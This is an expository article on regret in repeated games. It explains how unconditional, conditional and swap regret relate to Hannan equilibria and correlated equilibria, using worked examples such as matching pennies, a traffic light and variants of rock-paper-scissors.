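# Conditional and unconditional regret in repeated games, and the equilibria each leads to

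## What does each kind of regret measure?

In repeated games, regret is the amount by which a player's average payoff falls short of what a simple alternative would have earned over the same rounds. The literature mainly uses two kinds. *Unconditional regret* for an action is the shortfall relative to playing that action in every round. *Conditional regret* for having played j rather than k is the shortfall relative to playing k in every round where the player chose j, with all other rounds unchanged. Simple learning rules can drive either kind to zero. If every player eliminates unconditional regret, the long-run pattern of play approaches the Hannan set. If every player eliminates conditional regret, it approaches the set of correlated equilibria, which lies inside the Hannan set. The two measures are equivalent for a player with two actions. With three or more, a player can have no unconditional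 regret and still repeatedly choose one action when another would have earned more on average in those rounds.

### Games, actions and Nash equilibrium

A finite game has a finite number of players, each with a finite list of actions and a payoff function that assigns a number to every combination of the players' actions. Besides people, the players can be corporations, nations, computers or even genes (Hart and Mas-Colell, 2012, *Simple Adaptive Strategies*). Everyone chooses simultaneously, so no one can react to what the others do in that round.

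Matching pennies is about the smallest interesting case. Two players each show one side of a coin. The matcher earns 1 if the coins agree and 0 if they differ, and the mismatcher earns 1 if they differ and 0 if they agree. Showing heads is a *pure* action. Tossing the coin and showing whatever comes up is a *mixed* action, that is, a probability for each pure action, and a player who mixes cares about the expected payoff. (Many papers use the word "strategy" for what is here an action. In a repeated game it is better to keep "strategy" for the whole plan of what to do after every possible history.)

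A *Nash equilibrium* is a choice of action for every player, pure or mixed, such that no player can raise their expected payoff by changing only their own choice. Matching pennies has no Nash equilibrium in pure actions, because whichever sides are showing, one player would have done better by showing the other side. Its only equilibrium is for both players to toss fairly, since heads and tails each win half the time against a fair toss and neither player gains by favouring one. Two drivers deciding which side of the road to keep to have two pure equilibria, one in which both keep left and one in which both keep right. In every Nash equilibrium the players randomise independently, and much of the theory of regret depends on dropping that requirement.

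### The record of repeated play

Now let the same players play the same game again and again. After t rounds there is a record of t combinations of actions, and the most useful summary of it is the *empirical distribution of play*: for each combination s, the share of rounds in which the players chose exactly that combination,

$$z_t(s)=\frac{\text{number of rounds up to } t \text{ with combination } s}{t}.$$

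A *joint distribution* gives a probability for every combination of the players' actions, so it holds more information than the players' separate frequencies do. Foster and Vohra (1997), in *Calibrated Learning and Correlated Equilibrium*, describe a run of matching pennies in which the players alternate between both showing tails and both showing heads. Each player shows heads half the time, exactly as in the Nash equilibrium. But two independent fair coins would produce each of the four combinations in a quarter of the rounds, whereas here two combinations each occur in half the rounds and the other two never occur. The mismatcher loses every round, but no one could tell this from the separate frequencies alone.

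### Unconditional regret

Take one player who has m actions. Write a for the action this player chose in a given round, b for the combination of actions all the others chose in it, and u for the player's payoff, with the Greek letter τ counting the rounds. The unconditional regret for action k is

$$D(k)=\frac{1}{t}\sum_{\tau=1}^{t}\big[u(k,b_\tau)-u(a_\tau,b_\tau)\big].$$

D(k) is the average change in the player's payoff if they had played k in every round and everyone else's actions had stayed the same. The losing mismatcher above earned 0 in every round and would have won half of them by always showing heads, so D(heads) = 1/2. The same is true of tails. The winning matcher has D = −1/2 for both heads and tails, because either fixed action would have lost half the rounds. A negative value means the player did better than the fixed action would have. "No regret" therefore means no *positive*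 regret, and in a long game it means that any positive regret shrinks towards zero as the number of rounds grows.

No learning rule can guarantee results close to those of the best possible sequence of actions, which has the right action in every round. Blum and Mansour give a short proof in *Learning, Regret minimization, and Equilibria*. Suppose an adversary knows the player's probabilities in each round and makes the player's least likely action the only good one. With N actions, that action has probability at most 1/N, so the player expects to choose badly in at least a share 1 − 1/N of the rounds, while the best sequence never does. With three actions, that share is two thirds. Useful notions of regret therefore have to compare the player with a more limited class of alternatives, such as always playing a single fixed action, and the kinds of regret differ in which class they use.

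The formula also holds the other players' actions fixed. It credits action k with the payoff k would have earned against what the others did, ignoring how they might have responded. Fudenberg and Levine (1995), in *Conditional Universal Consistency*, illustrate this with the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which defecting always earns more than cooperating in the current round. For example, joint cooperation might give each player 3 and joint defection 1, while a lone defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. A player who always defects against tit-for-tat, the strategy of copying the opponent's previous move, earns 5 in the first round and 1 in each later round. If the player's moves were changed to cooperation but the opponent's stayed the same, the player would get 0 instead of 1 in every round after the first, so D(cooperate) is close to −1 and the player has no regret. Yet cooperating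 from the start would have earned 3 a round. Fudenberg and Levine conclude that criteria of this type suit settings in which a player meets a stream of anonymous opponents and cannot expect to influence them. The limitation applies equally to conditional regret.

### Conditional regret

Hart and Mas-Colell, in *A Simple Adaptive Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium* (2000), define conditional regret by restricting the same comparison to the rounds in which the player chose one particular action j:

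$$D(j,k)=\frac{1}{t}\sum_{\tau\le t:\;a_\tau=j}\big[u(k,b_\tau)-u(j,b_\tau)\big].$$

Blum and Mansour illustrate conditional regret with an investor who hears that "every time you bought IBM, you should have bought Microsoft instead". The comparison leaves all other purchases unchanged. A player with m actions tracks m(m − 1) conditional regrets, one for each ordered pair of different actions. D(j,j) is zero because replacing an action with itself changes nothing. To calculate these regrets, the player needs to know their own payoff function and what the others have played so far, but not the others' payoffs.

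D(j,k) sums the gains from switching to k over the rounds in which the player chose j, but divides by all t rounds, so its size reflects both how bad the mistake is and how often the player makes it. If a player uses j in one round out of a hundred and would have gained a full point each time by playing k, the conditional regret is only 0.01. If a mistake becomes rarer and rarer, its conditional regret goes to zero, even if the player never stops making it. This is reasonable for a measure of average payoff, but "no conditional regret" does not mean that every choice was sound.

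The other thing to notice is that a regret of either kind depends on the record only through the empirical distribution. Collecting together all rounds with the same combination of actions gives

$$D(j,k)=\sum_{b} z_t(j,b)\,\big[u(k,b)-u(j,b)\big],$$

where the sum runs over everything the others might play. The order of the rounds has dropped out. This is what makes regret so convenient for the study of equilibrium, since a statement about regrets is at once a statement about a joint distribution. It also marks a boundary. Fudenberg and Levine consider a matcher whose opponent alternates heads, tails, heads, tails without fail. A matcher who always shows heads wins half the rounds. Always showing tails would have won half as well, so the unconditional regret is zero, and so is the conditional regret for having shown heads rather than tails. A child would spot the alternation and win every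 time. Neither kind of regret registers it, because the pattern lies in the order of play, and the player's own action carries no information about it.

Fudenberg and Levine's remedy is to sort the rounds into categories, using only what the player knows before the outcome, and to compare the player with the best fixed action *within each category*. Sorting by the opponent's previous move immediately reveals the alternating opponent's pattern. A single category covering every round gives the comparison behind unconditional regret, while one category for each action the player is about to take gives the comparison behind conditional regret. Sorting by the player's own intended action can be useful because all the players see the same history. If they respond to it in related ways, one player's next action can be a good predictor of the others'.

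### Swap regret

Conditional regret considers one replacement at a time. An investor might regret both the IBM shares, which should have been Microsoft, and the Ford shares, which should have been Toyota. *Swap regret* makes all such corrections together. Let F be any rule that assigns to each action a substitute, possibly the action itself. Swap regret is the average gain from the best rule of this kind:

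$$S=\max_{F}\;\frac{1}{t}\sum_{\tau=1}^{t}\big[u(F(a_\tau),b_\tau)-u(a_\tau,b_\tau)\big]=\sum_{j}\max_{k} D(j,k).$$

The second equality holds because the substitute for j affects only the rounds in which the player chose j, so the player can pick the best substitute for each action separately and add up the gains. Since k may equal j, each term in the sum is at least zero, so swap regret, unlike the other two kinds, is never negative.

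Blum and Mansour describe all three regrets as comparisons with different sets of rules. Unconditional regret uses the N rules that send every action to the same substitute. Conditional regret uses the N(N − 1) rules that change only one action. Swap regret uses all N^N rules, which include both smaller sets, so swap regret is at least as large as either of the others. For ten actions, the three sets contain 10, 90 and 10 billion rules, but by the formula above, the 90 conditional regrets are enough to calculate swap regret exactly.

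### How the regrets are related

A single line of algebra ties unconditional to conditional regret. Every round belongs to exactly one of the player's own actions, so the sum that defines D(k) splits into one part for each action j, and each part is a conditional regret:

$$D(k)=\sum_{j} D(j,k).$$

If every conditional regret is at most some small number ε, then every unconditional regret is at most (m − 1)ε, since the term with j = k is zero. Hart and Mas-Colell explain that if, for each action j, a player does as well as any fixed action on the rounds in which they chose j, then they do as well as any fixed action overall.

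The converse does not hold, because the identity gives D(k) as a sum, and a sum can be zero or negative while some of its terms are positive. A player may gain a good deal by switching from j to k and lose as much by switching from some other action to k, in which case the gain and loss cancel in the unconditional regret for k.

Such cancelling requires at least two other actions to switch from, so it cannot happen when a player has only two actions. The identity then reads D(1) = D(2,1) and D(2) = D(1,2), so each unconditional regret is a conditional regret, and a rule that removes one kind removes the other. For example, the losing mismatcher's regret for not always having shown heads is 1/2, and so is the regret for having shown tails rather than heads, because the substitution changes nothing on the rounds where the mismatcher already showed heads. The mismatcher's swap regret, however,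 is 1, because reversing the coin in every round would have won all of them. Much of the intuition about learning in games comes from examples with two actions a side, where unconditional and conditional regret are equal.

### An example with three actions

In a three-number version of matching pennies, the learner and the opponent each name 1, 2 or 3 in every round, and the learner earns 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Suppose that in a third of the rounds the learner named 1 and the opponent named 2, in another third the learner named 2 and the opponent named 1, and in the remaining third both named 3.

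| Share of rounds | Learner played | Action that paid | Learner earned | Always 1 | Always 2 | Always 3 | Swapping 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1/3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1/3 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **Average** | | | **1/3** | **1/3** | **1/3** | **1/3** | **1** |

The learner averaged 1/3, as any fixed action would have, so all three unconditional regrets are zero. But whenever the learner played 1, action 2 would have won, and whenever it played 2, action 1 would have won, so D(1,2) and D(2,1) are both 1/3. Exchanging these two actions and leaving 3 alone would have won every round, so swap regret is 1 − 1/3 = 2/3. The learner did no better than random guessing, even though its own action revealed the opponent's action in every round.

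The remaining conditional regrets show why the mistake doesn't appear in the unconditional measure. Replacing 1 or 2 by 3 would have made no difference, so D(1,3) and D(2,3) are zero. Replacing 3 by 1 or 2 would have lost the third of the rounds that the learner got right, so D(3,1) and D(3,2) are both −1/3. For action 1, the identity gives D(1) = D(2,1) + D(3,1) = 1/3 − 1/3 = 0, because the gain from correcting the 2s cancels the loss from changing the 3s. Without the rounds in which the learner played 3, the learner would have been wrong every time, while always playing 1 would have won half the rounds, so the unconditional regret would be 1/2.

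The example does not depend on the exact thirds. Suppose the two kinds of wrong round each make up a share q of the record, and the correct rounds make up the remaining 1 − 2q. Always playing 3 would have earned the same as the learner did, so D(3) = 0 for every q. Always playing 1, or always playing 2, would have earned q, which gives an unconditional regret of q − (1 − 2q) = 3q − 1. This is zero or negative when q is at most 1/3, so the unconditional measure shows no problem, even though the two conditional regrets each equal q and swap regret equals 2q. For patterns of this shape, the concealed loss is largest at equal thirds.

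### How far swap regret can exceed conditional regret

In the example swap regret was twice the largest conditional regret. In general, write R for the largest positive conditional regret, or zero if there is none. Then

$$R\;\le\; S\;\le\; m\,R.$$

The proof follows from the formula for swap regret, which is a sum of m terms, one for each action. Each term is the gain from the best substitute for that action and lies between 0 and R. One term equals R, so the sum is at least R, and since there are m terms, it is at most mR. In the three-number game, swap regret is 2/3, which lies between the bounds of 1/3 and 1.

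Swap regret can reach either bound. It equals R when only one action needs replacing, and mR when every action needs replacing and all have the same conditional regret. For example, suppose the learner divides the rounds evenly among actions 1, 2 and 3, playing 1 when 2 wins, 2 when 3 wins and 3 when 1 wins. Each action then has a conditional regret of 1/3, and replacing all three raises the average payoff from 0 to 1.

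Since m is fixed, the inequality means that swap regret goes to zero exactly when all the positive conditional regrets do. The two are therefore interchangeable for studying where play ends up in the long run, and many authors treat them that way, but they are not interchangeable for judging a player's record after a given number of rounds. If the one-behind pattern is extended to a hundred actions, each played equally often, every positive conditional regret is only 0.01, even though the player has lost every round and could have won them all. A small bound on conditional regret therefore has to be read together with the number of actions.

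### Origins and names

These ideas came from two lines of work that were largely separate until the 1990s. One was about learning against an unknown opponent. Fudenberg and Levine credit David Blackwell in 1956 and James Hannan in 1957 with the first rules that guarantee a player will do about as well as the best fixed action, whatever the opponent does. Chen (1997), in *Applications of Play Against Past Strategies in Repetitions of a Game*, reports that Hannan bounded how far a player's total risk (expected loss) could exceed that of the best simple strategy chosen with knowledge of how often the opponent had made each choice. According to *A Conversation with James Hannan*, others fully appreciated his work on repeated games only late in his career.

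The other line of work concerned equilibrium. In 1974 Robert Aumann proposed letting players condition their actions on outside events, which led to correlated equilibrium. Each player holds a subjective probability distribution over these events, as Forges and Ray recall in *Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies* (2024). In *Strategically zero-sum games* (1978), Moulin and Vial considered a wider class of correlation schemes that included Aumann's. They asked in which games no such scheme could improve on a Nash equilibrium in which every player plays every action with positive probability. The Hannan set is usually traced to their paper as well as to Hannan's, although they were not studying learning.

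Foster and Vohra connected the two lines of research in 1997 by showing that play approaches the correlated equilibria if each player makes *calibrated* forecasts of the others' play and plays a best reply to them. Forecasts are calibrated if, for example, about 30 per cent of the rounds given a 30 per cent chance of heads come up heads. Fudenberg and Levine reached a similar conclusion with simpler rules in a paper that circulated from 1995 and was published in 1999. In 2000, Hart and Mas-Colell introduced *regret matching*, in which a player switches actions with probabilities proportional to the regrets. Of these papers, theirs uses the terms "conditional" and "unconditional" for the two kinds of regret.

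With economists, statisticians and computer scientists all contributing, the vocabulary is a muddle.

| Term used here | Alternative to the actual record | Other names |
|---|---|---|
| Unconditional regret | One fixed action in every round | External regret, Hannan regret |
| Conditional regret | Action k wherever the player chose j | Internal regret |
| Swap regret | The best substitute for every action at once | Often grouped with internal regret |

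The guarantee that unconditional regret will vanish however the other players behave is called "universal consistency" or "Hannan consistency". The same guarantee for conditional regret is called "universal calibration", which is related to calibrated forecasting but is not the same property. Hart and Mas-Colell explain in their 2012 overview that Hannan consistency is a property of a player's strategy in the repeated game, whereas the "Hannan set" is a collection of joint distributions for the game played once.

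Computer scientists tend to write regret in losses instead of payoffs, which reverses the signs, and to add it up over the rounds instead of averaging it. Blum and Mansour, for instance, work with cumulative losses throughout. The total regret may keep growing, but it must grow more slowly than the number of rounds, which is the same as saying that the average goes to zero.

The most confusing use of these terms is in *Satisfaction and Regret in Stackelberg Games* (White, Nguyen and Nguyen, 2024), a paper on games in which one player commits to a strategy before the other moves. It refers to "unconditional (or internal)" and "conditional (or external)" regrets, but unconditional regret is normally called external and conditional regret internal. Only the words in brackets are swapped. The formulas are the usual ones, and the paper pairs unconditional regret with Hannan equilibria and conditional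 regret with correlated equilibria, as is standard. A reader can tell what an unfamiliar paper means by "internal" or "external" from the sum in the definition, which runs over every round for unconditional regret and only over the rounds in which the player chose a particular action for conditional regret.

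## Which patterns of joint play leave no regret of each kind?

Both kinds of regret depend on the record of play only through its empirical distribution, so the regret formulas apply to any joint distribution of actions. For each player, ψ(a,b) is the probability that the player takes action a while the others take the combination b. Replacing the observed shares with ψ gives the regrets the player would have after a long game whose record matched ψ. The equilibria for each kind of regret are the joint distributions under which no player has a positive regret of that kind.

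### The two equilibria

A *Hannan equilibrium*, or coarse correlated equilibrium, is a joint distribution that satisfies

$$\sum_{a,b}\psi(a,b)\,\big[u(k,b)-u(a,b)\big]\;\le\;0$$

for every player and every action k of that player. A *correlated equilibrium* satisfies a separate inequality for each pair of the player's actions j and k:

$$\sum_{b}\psi(j,b)\,\big[u(k,b)-u(j,b)\big]\;\le\;0.$$

The left-hand sides are the unconditional regret D(k) and the conditional regret D(j,k) when ψ is the record of play. The *Hannan set* of a game is the set of all its Hannan equilibria.

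Both equilibria can be described using a mediator who draws a combination of actions from ψ, which everyone knows, and privately recommends to each player their own part of it. In a correlated equilibrium, players decide whether to obey after hearing the recommendation. Hearing j may tell a player something about what the others have heard, and j must still be a best reply given that information, provided the others obey. In a Hannan equilibrium, players decide before hearing the recommendation whether to follow it, whatever it turns out to be, or commit to one fixed action (Hartline 2026, *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*).

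A traffic light is a mediator of this kind. Suppose two drivers meet at a crossing. A driver who stops earns 0, one who goes while the other stops earns 1, and each earns −5 if they crash. The light shows green to one driver and red to the other, and each driver gets green half the time. A driver who sees green knows the other has red, so going earns 1 instead of 0. A driver who sees red knows the other is going, so stopping earns 0 instead of −5. Obeying the light is always best, so this is a correlated equilibrium, and each driver earns 1/2 on average. Independent coin tosses could not produce it, because two drivers who each went at random half the time would crash in a quarter of the rounds.

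In the Hannan version, the promise to obey must be binding, because a player may well want to break it after seeing the recommendation. This makes Hannan equilibrium an odd prediction for a one-off game. A repeated game needs neither a mediator nor a promise, because the players' shared history can correlate their actions, and the inequalities only describe the resulting record of play.

### Vanishing regret and the approach to equilibrium

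The empirical distribution of play approaches the Hannan set if and only if every player's positive unconditional regrets go to zero. The same proof shows that it approaches the set of correlated equilibria if and only if every player's positive conditional regrets go to zero.

If a record approaches the set, its positive regrets shrink to zero. No distribution in the set has a positive regret. Each regret is a sum of payoff differences weighted by the shares in the record, so joint distributions that are close together have nearly equal regrets.

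For the other direction, suppose all positive regrets vanish but the record does not approach the set. Then for some fixed δ > 0, the record is at least δ away from the set in infinitely many rounds. The space of joint distributions is closed and bounded, so the empirical distributions in some subsequence of those rounds converge to a limit ψ*. The regrets along the subsequence converge to the regrets of ψ*, so ψ* has no positive regret and belongs to the set. But every distribution in the subsequence is at least δ away from the set, so ψ* must be too, which is a contradiction.

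Hart and Mas-Colell prove the conditional version with a tolerance ε. All players' conditional regrets end up no larger than ε if and only if the record of play approaches the set of *correlated ε-equilibria*, which satisfy the same inequalities with ε in place of zero on the right. This holds whether the players choose their actions by a learning rule, a habit, a prearranged script or any other method. If only one player's regrets vanish, only that player's inequalities hold in the limit.

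The record of play can approach the set of correlated equilibria without converging to any one of them. Suppose the two drivers who must choose a side of the road both keep left on the first day, right for the next two days, left for the next four, and so on, doubling the stretch each time. They are in a Nash equilibrium every day, and neither ever has a positive regret of either kind. Yet the share of days on the left keeps swinging between about one third and two thirds, so the record never converges, even though it is always a correlated equilibrium. The theorem guarantees that, for any chosen distance, the record eventually stays within that distance of the set, though the nearest equilibrium may change from round to round. If the record does converge, the limit need not be a Nash equilibrium, as the traffic light example shows.

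### The shape of the two sets

The definitions consist of finitely many linear inequalities in the probabilities ψ(a,b), so each set is a convex polytope, a flat-sided body with a finite number of corners. In a two-player game with four actions each, a joint distribution consists of 16 probabilities. Eight inequalities define the Hannan set, and 24 define the set of correlated equilibria. Linear programming can find the member of either set with, say, the highest total payoff.

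Convexity means that any mixture of two equilibria is another equilibrium of the same type. Nash equilibria lack this property. "Both left" and "both right" are Nash equilibria of the driving game, but an even mixture of them is not, because drivers who choose independently cannot produce it. If each tossed a coin, they would choose different sides half the time. Hart and Mas-Colell describe the set of Nash equilibria as a mathematically complex set of fixed points, and give this as one reason not to expect simple adaptive procedures to reach it in every game.

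The three concepts are nested. Every Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium, because under independent play a recommendation gives a player no information about the others' actions, and a Nash equilibrium gives positive probability only to best replies. Every correlated equilibrium is a Hannan equilibrium, because D(k) is the sum of the conditional regrets D(j,k) over j. Since every finite game has a Nash equilibrium, both polytopes are nonempty. *Limits and limitations of no-regret learning in games* (Monnot and Piliouras, 2017) points out that the correlated equilibria and the Hannan set coincide when every player has only two actions.

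The concepts differ only when the players' actions are correlated. If the players randomise independently, every Hannan equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium, because the Hannan inequality then requires that no fixed action would earn a player a higher expected payoff against the opponents' same independent play, which is the definition of Nash equilibrium.

Hartline separates all three with a version of rock-paper-scissors in which the payoff is 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and −6 to each player for a tie. In the only Nash equilibrium, both players choose evenly at random, so they tie a third of the time and average −2. If a mediator instead picks evenly among the six combinations that are not ties, the average rises to 0. A player told "paper" knows that the opponent was told rock or scissors with equal probability. Playing paper therefore averages 0, while switching to rock averages −2.5 and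 switching to scissors −3.5, so this is a correlated equilibrium.

If the mediator instead uses only two combinations, scissors against paper and paper against scissors, with equal probability, the average payoff is still 0. No fixed action beats that, since rock earns 0, scissors −2.5 and paper −3.5, so this is a Hannan equilibrium. But a player told "paper" knows that the opponent has scissors, and would much rather play rock. The conditional regret for playing paper rather than rock is 1. For playing scissors rather than rock it is −1, because scissors was winning. The unconditional regret for rock is the sum of the two, which is 0.

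### A profitable agreement that conditional regret rules out

The Hannan equilibrium in that example had an unconditional regret of exactly zero, the most a Hannan equilibrium can have. The next game has one with regret below zero. Each cell lists the row player's payoff, then the column player's.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 2, 2 | 0, 0 | 0, 3 | 0, 0 |
| **2** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 | 0, 0 | 0, 3 |
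| **3** | 3, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **4** | 0, 0 | 3, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Suppose the players spend half the rounds at (1,1) and half at (2,2), so that each earns 2 per round. A row player who always chose 1, or always chose 2, would match the column player half the time and average 1. Action 3 would earn 3 against the column player's 1 and nothing against 2, and action 4 would earn nothing against 1 and 3 against 2, so each would average 1.5. No fixed action earns more than 1.5, so every unconditional regret is at most −0.5. By symmetry the same holds for the column player, so this pattern of play is a Hannan equilibrium.

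This pattern of play is far from a correlated equilibrium. Whenever the row player chose 1, the column player was also at 1, and 3 would have earned one point more. Whenever the row player chose 2, action 4 would have earned one point more. Both conditional regrets are 1/2, and making both replacements would have raised the average from 2 to 3, so the swap regret is 1. Actions 3 and 4 each exploit the agreement in only half the rounds. A fixed deviation plays the same action in every round, while a conditional one can use the player's scheduled action to choose the replacement that works in that round.

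No correlated equilibrium of this game gives both players 2. If (1,1) has positive probability, a row player told to play 1 gains by switching to 3, which earns one point more against the column player's 1 and the same against everything else. The same argument, with 2 and 4 in place of 1 and 3, rules out (2,2). Every remaining combination gives the players at most 3 in total, compared with 4 under the agreement. Players who remove only unconditional regret can therefore sustain a joint payoff at least a third higher than any available to players who also remove conditional regret. An individual player has good reason to remove conditional regret too, but the group may be worse off when everyone does.

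### Equilibria made of dominated actions

The Hannan set can also contain play in which the players use only strictly dominated actions. An action is *strictly dominated* if some other action, pure or mixed, earns more against everything the others might do. Viossat and Zapechelnyuk (2012) construct a Hannan equilibrium of this kind in *No-regret Dynamics and Fictitious Play*.

In their game, two players each name A or B, and both earn 1 if the letters agree and 0 if they differ. Each letter also has a duplicate, A⁻ or B⁻, which counts as the same letter but lowers its user's payoff by ε. For any positive ε, A strictly dominates A⁻, and B strictly dominates B⁻. If the players spend half the rounds at (A⁻,A⁻) and half at (B⁻,B⁻), each earns 1 − ε. Always playing A would avoid the penalty but match the opponent only half the time, for an average of 1/2. Always playing B would earn the same,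 and always playing either duplicate would earn less. If ε is at most 1/2, no fixed action beats 1 − ε, so the distribution belongs to the Hannan set.

With a penalty of 0.4, each player earns 0.6 and could have earned 1 by playing the original action instead of its duplicate every time. The unconditional regret for A is 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1, because switching to A for good also gives up coordination in half the rounds, which loses more than avoiding the penalty saves. The conditional regret for replacing A⁻ with A is half of 0.4, or 0.2, because the player switches only in the rounds where they used A⁻, and so avoids the penalty without losing coordination.

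A correlated equilibrium never uses a strictly dominated action. If k earns more than j against every b, every difference u(k,b) − u(j,b) in the inequality for j and k is positive, so the sum can be zero or less only if ψ(j,b) is zero for all b. If only a mixed action dominates j, we can average the sums in the inequalities for j, weighting each k by its probability in the mixture. This average is positive whenever j has positive probability, so at least one of the inequalities fails.

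The argument also bounds how often a player can have used a dominated action in a finite record. If k always earns at least δ more than j, then the conditional regret D(j,k) is at least δ times the share of rounds in which the player used j. For example, if D(j,k) is 0.01 and j always earns at least 0.2 less than k, the player used j in at most 5 per cent of the rounds.

The same proof also eliminates actions that become dominated in the remaining game once other actions have probability zero. If repeated elimination leaves one action for each player, that combination is the game's only correlated equilibrium. Viossat and Zapechelnyuk show that the Hannan set of such a game can be much larger. In one of their examples, the two players' payoffs are always equal and elimination leaves a single combination, but the Hannan set includes an even mixture of the three combinations on the diagonal.

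The result requires *strict* domination. In the four-action game above, action 1 never earns the row player more than action 3 and sometimes earns less, but (1,3) is still a Nash equilibrium because every action earns the row player nothing when the column player plays 3.

Viossat and Zapechelnyuk conclude that convergence to the Hannan set is often of very little use for predicting what players will do. Having no unconditional regret does not guarantee that a player avoids dominated actions, though many familiar learning rules do avoid them because of how they choose actions.

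### Where unconditional regret is enough

In two-player zero-sum games, the Hannan set is much more informative. Let u(a,b) be the row player's payoff when the row player chooses a and the column player chooses b, so the column player receives −u(a,b). For any Hannan equilibrium, let U be the row player's average payoff, and let p and q be the *marginals*, the frequencies with which the row and column players each use their own actions. Let u(k,q) be the row player's expected payoff from playing action k against the mix q, and let u(p,l) be the row player's expected payoff from playing the mix p against action l.

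Since the row player has no positive regret, no fixed action k earns more than U against q. Since the column player has none either, no fixed action l pushes the row player below U against p. Finally, u(p,q) is an average of the payoffs u(k,q) and also an average of the payoffs u(p,l), so it lies between the smallest u(p,l) and the largest u(k,q). Together these facts give

$$\max_k u(k,q)\;\le\;U\;\le\;\min_l u(p,l)\;\le\;u(p,q)\;\le\;\max_k u(k,q).$$

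The chain begins and ends with the same number, so all its terms are equal. The row player cannot get more than U against q, and the column player cannot hold the row player to less than U against p. The marginals p and q therefore form a Nash equilibrium and are optimal strategies, and U is the *value* of the game, the most the row player can guarantee.

For a finite record of play, the largest u(k,q) minus the smallest u(p,l) measures how far the marginals are from optimal. Viossat and Zapechelnyuk observe that this difference equals the sum of the two players' largest unconditional regrets. If each of those regrets is 0.01, each player's marginal guarantees a payoff within 0.02 of the best that player can guarantee.

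In a two-player zero-sum game, play without unconditional regret already has optimal frequencies and an average payoff equal to the value. Removing conditional regret as well cannot improve either, but it can change the joint distribution. In rock-paper-scissors, where a tie pays 0, suppose both players always make the same choice and spend a third of the rounds on each. The frequencies are optimal, the average payoff is the value, and neither player has unconditional regret. Both have conditional regret, because paper would have won every time they chose rock. Hartline's statement that Nash, correlated and coarse correlated equilibria are equal in two-player zero-sum games is therefore true of each player's frequencies and payoffs, but not of the joint distributions.

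In a correlated equilibrium, the column player's conditional frequencies are also optimal after every recommendation to the row player. Obeying a recommendation is a best reply to those frequencies, so it earns the row player at least the value of the game. The payoffs after the different recommendations average out to the value, so each must equal it exactly, and no reply to those frequencies can earn more. In rock-paper-scissors the even mixture is the only optimal strategy, so a player's own action gives no information about the opponent's, and the only correlated equilibrium is the Nash equilibrium. These results concern averages over the record, and play may still cycle from round to round.

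Monnot and Piliouras find something similar in large congestion games, where the cost of a road or other resource depends on how heavily the players use it. As each player's share of the traffic shrinks, every Hannan equilibrium concentrates on outcomes in which nearly all players have little to gain by changing route.

### Which Hannan equilibria can players reach?

The equivalence proof shows that players without unconditional regret end up near the Hannan set. Monnot and Piliouras show that such players can reach any equilibrium in the set, not just those in some small, sensible part of it. For each Hannan equilibrium, they construct learning rules that lead to that equilibrium when everyone uses them and that leave their users with no lasting regret, whatever their opponents do.

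Suppose first that all the probabilities are fractions with a common denominator K. The players agree in advance on a list of K combinations in which each combination appears in proportion to its probability, and they play through the list repeatedly. If anyone departs from the list, every other player permanently switches to an ordinary rule that removes unconditional regret. When everyone keeps to the list, the record of play converges to the chosen equilibrium. Each full pass leaves no positive regret, and an unfinished pass at the end adds at most a bounded amount, which becomes negligible when averaged over all rounds. After a departure, the fallback rule removes regret, and the regret from the finite stretch before the switch also becomes negligible in the average, so the guarantee holds in both cases.

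Monnot and Piliouras approximate irrational probabilities. A fixed schedule that never repeats exactly would also work if its shares converge to the desired probabilities, since by the equivalence its regrets vanish too. Monnot and Piliouras add that the construction also works for conditional regret, so players with no conditional regret can reach any correlated equilibrium.

In the game with penalised duplicates, the schedule alternates between (A⁻,A⁻) and (B⁻,B⁻). Both players then use dominated actions forever, under rules that protect them from unconditional regret against any opponent. *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* (Piliouras, Gemp and colleagues, 2026) likewise constructs no-regret algorithms that converge to equilibria made up entirely of strictly dominated actions. Some of these are *strong* Hannan equilibria, in which any fixed deviation would make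 the player strictly worse off, so the problem does not depend on ties.

In *Equilibria in Repeated Games under No-Regret with Dynamic Benchmarks*, Crippa, Gur and Light (2023) try to shrink the set by holding players to a higher standard than the best fixed action. They compare a player with the best sequence of actions that changes only a limited number of times. In their example, two sellers each charge a price of 2 or 4. If the rival charges 4 in the first third of the rounds and 2 afterwards, either fixed price earns an average of 8 a round, but switching from 4 to 2 when the rival does earns 8⅔. Whatever the others do, a player can match the average payoff of the best such sequence in the long run, as long as the permitted number of changes grows more slowly than the number of rounds.

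Crippa and colleagues prove that, even under the higher standard, the Hannan set is still the smallest closed set that contains the long-run outcomes of all such strategies. Their proof again uses a repeating schedule. Between two changes, the comparison sequence uses one fixed action against many complete passes through the schedule, and that action does no better there than it would over the whole game. The sequence can gain only in the incomplete passes around each change, and there are too few changes for those gains to affect the average. Conditional regret is different because it sorts the rounds by the player's own action, which in a schedule can reveal what the others are doing in that round. Crippa and colleagues conjecture that, in general, standards lead to the Hannan set if they ignore the player's own actions and to the correlated equilibria if they use them.

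Crippa and colleagues' players also have less information, since each sees only their own payoff and must use it to detect the others' departures from the schedule. To make every departure visible, the proof assumes that different actions by the others always give the player different payoffs. Crippa and colleagues justify this by adding to each payoff an amount that depends only on what the others do, which leaves every comparison between the player's own actions unchanged. But the addition changes what a player can learn from a payoff, because with the original payoffs, a departure that didn't change the payoff from the player's scheduled action could go unnoticed.

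These constructions are more like contracts than learning, because the players need to share a schedule before the game begins. Crippa and colleagues acknowledge that theirs relies on perfect coordination, since a single departure ends it. So the results do not suggest that ordinary learners will end up playing dominated actions. They do show that any sharper prediction requires knowing something about the game or the particular rules the players use, in addition to the absence of unconditional regret.

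How much this matters varies from game to game. Monnot and Piliouras compare the total cost of the worst Hannan equilibrium with that of the worst Nash equilibrium. In games with two players and two actions each, the ratio is at most 2, but if either player has a third action, it can be arbitrarily large. However, when they generated a million random games with two actions per player and a million with three, the two costs were equal in many of them, and the number of games fell rapidly as the ratio increased.

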